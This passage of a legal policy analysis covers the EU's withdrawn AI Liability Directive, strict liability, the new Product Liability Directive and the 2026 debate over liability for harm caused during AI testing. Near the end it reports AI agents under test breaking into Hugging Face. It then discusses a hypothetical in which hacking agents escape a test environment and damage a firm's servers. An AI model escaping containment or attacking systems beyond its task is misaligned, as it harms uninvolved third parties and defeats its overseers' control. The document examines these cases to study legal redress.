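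This objection is stronger where a country applies ordinary fault-based liability to street-sweeping machines with a human driver. Under option 2, someone hit by an autonomous sweeper might get compensation without proving fault, while someone hit by one with a human driver would have to prove it. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies also wanted similar risks to fall under similar rules. An EU law limited to AI could not have solved this problem, although it would usually not have arisen with cars, because both autonomous and ordinary ones would have fallen under strict liability.

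The lack of products on the market was a stronger reason in 2022. Lawmakers would have had to list technologies before knowing how risky they were or who would control them, and a vague list would have left companies unsure whether they had to buy insurance. But the rules on proof were also written for products that mostly did not exist yet, and the Commission presented this as an advantage because the law would be ready in time. Option 2 would also have let the Commission add technologies later, so the list could have begun with one or two clear cases, such as large autonomous drones.

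Under the EU principle of proportionality, a measure should go no further than its aim requires. The European Commission argued that nobody could know whether strict liability was necessary until courts had tried the milder rules. This is reasonable if mistakes are easy to correct, but here a mistaken delay would have harmed victims who could not prove fault. The Commission accepted that any such gap in protection would last until the evidence had been collected and assessed.

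The impact assessment says strict liability could discourage businesses from choosing AI products over conventional ones, but that savings from clearer rules would probably offset this. Its insurance estimates also suggest little effect on the uptake of AI. Making claims easier to prove would by itself add €5.4 million to €16.1 million a year to liability premiums across the EU. With strict liability as well, the increase would be €8.9 million to €26.8 million, and with compulsory insurance on top it would be €12.4 million to €37.6 million. EU businesses and individuals were already paying about €42 billion a year for general liability insurance.

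These sums are tiny, but they depend on an assumption that the three packages would raise AI-related premiums by 15%, 25% and 35%. No insurer had priced such policies from real accident records. Even if the EU-wide total were small, a start-up with twenty delivery robots might face a steep premium. The fear of slower uptake was therefore not unreasonable, but the Commission's figures did not support it.

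### The review after five years

Article 5 would have required the Commission to review the directive five years after the deadline for countries to write it into national law. The review would have covered strict liability and compulsory insurance in particular. The Commission planned to look at which autonomous products had reached the market, how often they injured bystanders, and whether victims still went uncompensated despite the easier rules on proof. The Commission could have drawn on reports from national governments, incidents recorded under the AI Act and a separate review of motor insurance law.

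Waiting would have given insurers time to gather accident data, as they had asked. But some of the evidence would have been hard to collect, because people who give up when a lawsuit looks hopeless leave no judgment or settlement behind. The European Commission noted that its estimates of victims' costs left these people out. A low number of claims could therefore have meant that the rules were working or that they were failing, though incident reports might have helped show which. The review would also have obliged the Commission only to assess the question, leaving it free to propose nothing.

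### The dispute over strict liability

Strict liability is attractive mainly because it removes the dispute about fault, which the 2022 proposal largely left in place. Under strict liability, the parents in the stroller case would not have needed an expert to explain what the city should have done differently. They might still have had to prove causation, unless the law required them to show only that the robot was involved in the accident.

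The operator would not necessarily bear the final cost. If a defect caused the accident, the operator's insurer could compensate the victim and then claim the money back from the manufacturer, whose insurer could in turn pursue the software developer. Companies with experts and access to the files would argue about the cause after the victim had been paid.

The case against strict liability depends partly on who can prevent accidents. As the European Commission observed, strict liability encourages safety only if the person who pays has affordable ways to avoid harm. A city that uses robots can keep their sensors clean, but it can't retrain their vision software. The backend operator often can, which is a good reason to include it in a strict liability rule, as Parliament did.

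Another objection to strict liability is that some AI systems disadvantage people even when they work properly. Hacker distinguishes systems that society expects to cause no harm, such as autonomous vehicles and medical AI, from systems designed to rank and reject people, such as credit scoring. He would reserve truly strict liability for high-risk systems of the first kind. The recruitment software in the earlier example shows why. If two hundred people apply for one job, 199 must be rejected, and nobody thinks the employer owes them all compensation. Someone must first decide which rejections were wrongful, which brings back much of the dispute strict liability is meant to avoid.

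Two studies for Parliament later reopened the question. One of them, Hacker's *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2024), written for Parliament's research service, criticised the Commission for considering too few options and cutting short its analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, one neglected option was to combine strict liability with caps on compensation. The criticism is fair, since Parliament had asked for that combination in 2020 and option 2 contained no EU-wide cap. A cap would have addressed the worry about unpredictable premiums, but it would have reduced compensation for the most seriously injured.

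Hacker discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability. He also recommended extending the proposal to cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and eventually replacing it with a regulation on software liability. A regulation would leave less room for national differences than a directive because it applies directly in every EU country.

In July 2025, Parliament published Andrea Bertolini's study *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* for its legal affairs committee. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems* reports that Bertolini concluded that neither the 2022 proposal nor the reformed law on defective products dealt adequately with the risks of high-risk AI, and called for a dedicated strict liability regime. According to MLex (2025), he considered the original proposal worse than no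 legislation and suggested rewriting it as a strict liability rule.

His criticism is persuasive for robots and vehicles, where the 2022 proposal would have left victims with an expensive argument about fault. But he uses the AI Act's definition of high-risk systems, which also covers recruitment and credit scoring, and Hacker's distinction suggests that this category is too broad for strict liability. Parliament's 2020 definition would probably have fitted better, because it concerned harm that is random and beyond what anyone could reasonably expect, which does not describe an applicant losing out to a better-qualified rival.

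## The withdrawal, the reactions and the law that remains

The Commission approved the withdrawal of the 2022 proposal eight days before Parliament published Bertolini's study on 24 July 2025. After almost three years with the text, neither Parliament nor the national governments had adopted a position on it.

### Waiting for the AI Act

In Parliament the proposal went to the Legal Affairs Committee. The rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's position, was Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right EPP group who had also written the 2020 resolution on strict liability. According to Parliament's timeline of the file, work stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and resumed when the Commission sent its updated text in July 2024. The pause took up about 22 of the 28 months between the proposal and the withdrawal announcement.

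Meanwhile the EU was revising the Product Liability Directive to include software, and governments questioned the need for a second liability law. Paolo Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes diplomats as indifferent to the proposal from the start. Voss acknowledged in July 2024 that the two laws overlapped, but thought the product rules left enough loopholes to justify pursuing the AI directive.

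In October 2024, the Council of the European Union circulated comments from fourteen governments. France recalled that at a meeting of government experts on 17 May, most countries had expressed major reservations about continuing the negotiations. It was the only one of the fourteen to ask outright that talks not resume. It argued that its own liability law had worked for new technologies before, and that the Commission had not identified a clear problem to solve. Sweden went nearly as far. It wanted to delete the presumptions and saw no need for the disclosure rules. Finland strongly opposed disclosure before a lawsuit.

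Other governments thought the proposal did too little. Austria considered the relief for victims minimal and reported that its stakeholders disagreed about much of the text but all found it very complicated. The Netherlands liked rebuttable presumptions in general, but feared that the proposal's conditions would make proof harder for Dutch claimants than it already was. It gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair, either because the software failed to recognise the chair or because the software recognised it but the steering failed. To use the presumption of causality, the parents would first have had to prove that the software was responsible, which they could not know.

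A few governments were more favourable. Croatia accepted the presumption because its own rules on dangerous objects work in a similar way. Italy could accept it as long as it did not become strict liability in effect, and Lithuania wanted to keep it with fewer conditions.

Voss pressed ahead with the directive and on 21 January 2025 set out a timetable that would have led to a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026. A six-week consultation opened on 3 February 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025), which also gives the timetable. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing. But Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative preparing the opinion of Parliament's Internal Market Committee, had called the directive "premature and unnecessary" in a January draft. Voss himself said that lawmakers should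 consider dropping the text if it added no value for businesses, consumers or governments, in a debate reported by Stieffatre in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

### From announcement to formal withdrawal

On 11 February 2025, eight days after the consultation opened, the European Commission adopted its *Commission work programme 2025* (2025), which listed 37 proposals for withdrawal, including the AI Liability Directive. The privacy association IAPP quotes the Commission's reason for withdrawing the directive as "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission added that it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different type of approach.

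After the announcement, Parliament and the Council had about six months to change the Commission's mind. In March a Commission official told the Internal Market Committee that the proposal could be kept if both institutions committed to extensive work on it. Euronews' *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August* (2025) reported that national governments had not yet discussed the planned withdrawal at working level. In May the committee published its opinion, which repeated Złotowski's verdict and urged the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejection.

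The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025. It became formal on 6 October with a notice in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its legal acts. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) has 32 entries, including COM(2022) 496, the AI Liability Directive.

Parliament could still have challenged the withdrawal in the EU's Court of Justice. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone had predicted that a challenge would probably fail unless the Commission had justified its decision inadequately. On 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee, where Voss had led the work on the directive, voted against suing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

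### Why the Commission dropped it

Good evidence supports the official explanation. The Council normally adopts such laws by qualified majority, so a text that most governments have major reservations about cannot pass without changes. The changes they wanted were also hard to combine. The Netherlands wanted to extend the presumption to the whole link between fault and damage, while Italy was already worried about disguised strict liability and Sweden wanted no presumption at all.

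The Commission was making a prediction when it cited "no foreseeable agreement", because the Council had not voted, Parliament had not drafted its position, and the two had not begun to negotiate. In several of their complaints, governments asked for a simpler and stronger text, which the Commission could have tried to write before withdrawing the proposal.

Deadlock also does not explain the timing. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner responsible for relations with Parliament and the Council, said the Commission had looked for proposals that were stuck, sometimes for many years. That describes most of the list, since 24 of the 32 entries in the final notice date from 2021 or earlier. The liability proposal was newer, and its long pause in Parliament had ended only seven months before.

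The drive to simplify EU law explains the timing better. According to LexisNexis' *EU to withdraw AI Liability Directive unless Parliament and Council commit* (2025), the Commission added the proposal to the list at the last minute, after pressure from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy. Simplification was the theme of the whole work programme, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was promising to cut red tape for AI companies.

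Simplification is less convincing as a reason for dropping this particular law. According to Austria's comments, the Commission had told governments that the proposal was not meant to create new obligations for providers or deployers. It would have exposed careless companies to more successful claims, which is a real cost, but not paperwork. Virkkunen herself argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, as IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports. Minimum harmonisation would indeed have left many national differences in place, though fewer than remain without it.

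A third explanation is American pressure. US Vice President JD Vance attacked European tech regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris in the same week as the announcement. Frattone thinks this may have influenced the Commission, but notes that the proposal already had poor prospects. The withdrawal was listed at the last minute, so nobody can rule out Vance's influence. But the only evidence for it is the timing, whereas the governments' reservations were nine months old and LexisNexis names a commissioner who pushed for the withdrawal. The most likely explanation is that weak support in the Council made the proposal easy to drop, and the simplification drive gave the Commission a reason to do it that February.

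### Who objected and who was relieved

Voss blamed lobbying. He told the IAPP that big technology companies were terrified of being held accountable and that the Commission had caved in to them. He offered no direct evidence, though the industry welcomed the result. The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, asked the Commission to go further and review other pending digital laws.

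Voss also argued that opponents had misunderstood the proposal when they said the AI Act made it unnecessary, because the AI Act tries to prevent harm while liability law deals with harm that has happened anyway. This distinction is correct, but it doesn't answer the opponents' stronger argument, which was that victims could already use national law and the new product liability rules, so lawmakers should find out how well those worked before adding to them. The EPP, Voss's own group, wanted such an assessment first. According to Sasdelli, the liberal Renew group and the far-right Patriots joined the EPP in rejecting the proposal in the Internal Market Committee.

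The Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act, called the withdrawal a setback for Europe's influence on AI governance. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reported that he and Voss later wrote to the Commission, asking it to include an updated version of the directive in its next digital simplification package. The request was shrewd, because one set of rules on proof could plausibly count as simpler than 27 national ones. Civil-society organisations also protested in an open letter and called for a robust liability framework.

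Lawyers who advise companies disagreed about whether business had gained from the withdrawal. Peter Craddock of the law firm Keller and Heckman said victims of AI discrimination still had remedies under national law, and that differences between national laws did not usually change the outcome much. Ani Nozadze, a compliance specialist, expected a patchwork of national rules that would cost small companies most. Craddock may be right about the typical dispute, but the governments' comments make his view doubtful when the defendant holds the evidence. Austrian law, unlike French law, generally doesn't allow gathering evidence before a lawsuit.

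Frattone concluded that the withdrawal hurt victims more than companies. Businesses would still have needed local lawyers under the proposal, because it didn't change each country's definition of fault. Claimants, however, lost a way to get documents and a presumption they could have used. Frattone also thought the text was vague and full of loopholes, and suggested that rules for particular sectors might be easier to agree on than a general law.

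### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

The main EU liability law that remains is Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern older ones. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian firms, explains that a producer may have to pay for harm from a faulty update or a missing security update, as long as it still controls the software. Victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage.

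Under Article 9, a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the producer to disclose relevant evidence. The AI system does not have to be high-risk. The claimant must already have sued, which is why Finland preferred this model to the 2022 proposal.

Article 10 still makes the claimant prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but it gives courts several rebuttable presumptions:

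- The court presumes a defect if the producer withholds evidence it should have disclosed, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for instance because the technology is so complex, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant has shown that they are likely.

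The last presumption comes close to what the expert group wanted in 2019, and it helps an injured person more than anything in the 2022 proposal. In the stroller case, the parents could sue the robot's manufacturer without proving carelessness. They would have to persuade the court that the vision software probably missed the stroller, and the manufacturer would then have to disprove it. One risk for the parents is the "state-of-the-art" defence, which protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. A company might well try this defence if its system learned something unexpected.

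The directive is much less useful outside this kind of case. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for business, and loss of private data. Claims are mainly against manufacturers, though importers and some sellers can be liable in their place. An organisation that merely uses an AI system is not liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified the product.

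| Claim | New Product Liability Directive | 2022 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| An injured child sues the maker of a drone with defective software | Helps, and no need to prove fault | Would have helped if the maker was at fault |
| Parents sue a city that failed to update its cleaning robot | Does not apply | Could have helped |
| A shop sues the maker of a robot that crashed into its stock | Does not apply | Could have helped |
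| A rejected job applicant sues for discrimination | Does not apply | Uncertain, because this liability may be strict |
| A stranger's AI agent causes a purely financial loss | Does not apply | Could have helped where national law compensates such losses |

Financial losses may become the most common of these. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for injuries but not for lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its agent causes. The 2022 proposal would probably not have helped those customers either, because it excluded claims based on a contract.

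National law governs everything marked "does not apply" in the middle column. For a while, it may also govern some claims that the directive does cover. Member states have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, and on 4 December Januschewsky found that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Until a country has transposed a directive, a victim normally can't rely on it against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

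### The dispute in 2026

The subject came up again after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, said that several members of Parliament saw a gap in the law, because neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected when large AI companies ran experiments that could hurt them. Virkkunen maintained at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

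The full Parliament argued over the withdrawal on 22 October 2026, during a debate on international AI rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors.

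The phone charger comparison supports the existing law better than the proposal the Commission withdrew. If defective AI software injures someone, the new Product Liability Directive will treat its maker much like the maker of the charger. The 2022 proposal would have required proof of fault, which the charger's owner does not have to provide. Kokalari's reply has a different weakness, since the AI Act gives victims no claim to compensation, as Benifei pointed out in an interview cited in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

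Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal. He said the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council", that Parliament and the Council had not agreed, and that nobody expected them to do so soon. He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. His account of the Council's reluctance fits the governments' comments. Parliament and the Council had indeed not agreed, but they had never negotiated. Soares links the Commission's defence to a written question, E-10-2026-003743, in which lawmakers called for the directive's revival.

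The Commission's critics have since invoked its 2025 promise to assess another approach. In November 2026, Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) cited the promise after a seminar with the mother of a 14-year-old American boy who had died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. The group said the assessment should examine how easily families can seek redress. Renew had helped to reject the 2022 proposal in committee in 2025, so opposing that text need not mean opposing any new one.

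### Would the 2022 rules have covered harm during testing?

Suppose a company tests AI agents on hacking tasks, and the agents escape the test environment and break into a European hosting firm's servers. The firm spends a large sum on repairs and wants the company to reimburse it, but the two have no contract.

The 2022 proposal would probably have applied to this claim, because businesses could bring claims under it and no human decision came between the agents' actions and the harm. But it would have given the firm little help. A general-purpose agent under test would usually not have been a high-risk system, so the firm could not have obtained an order to disclose the test logs, or the presumption of a breach that applied if the defendant disobeyed such an order.

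The firm would therefore have had to prove carelessness by other means, such as the company's public statements or a regulator's findings. It could not easily have relied on the AI Act to set the standard of care, because the Act largely exempts testing before a system reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. The firm would have had to rely on national law, under which a court might well find it careless to run hacking agents without properly isolating them.

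Even then, the presumption of causality might not have helped the claimant, since it covered only the link between the fault and the AI's output. If the fault was poor isolation, the agents might have issued the same commands in a sealed environment, where they would have harmed nobody. The poor isolation mattered because it let those commands reach the firm's servers, and the claimant would have had to prove that link without the presumption. The presumption would have been more useful if the company had been careless in training the agents or in setting their task.

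The new Product Liability Directive does not help the hosting firm, because it is a business and the agents were not yet on the market. Van Sparrentak is right that testing is a gap in the law, but reviving the 2022 text would fill little of it. Filling the gap would require at least disclosure orders for systems under test, and perhaps strict liability for companies that test agents capable of attacking others. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.
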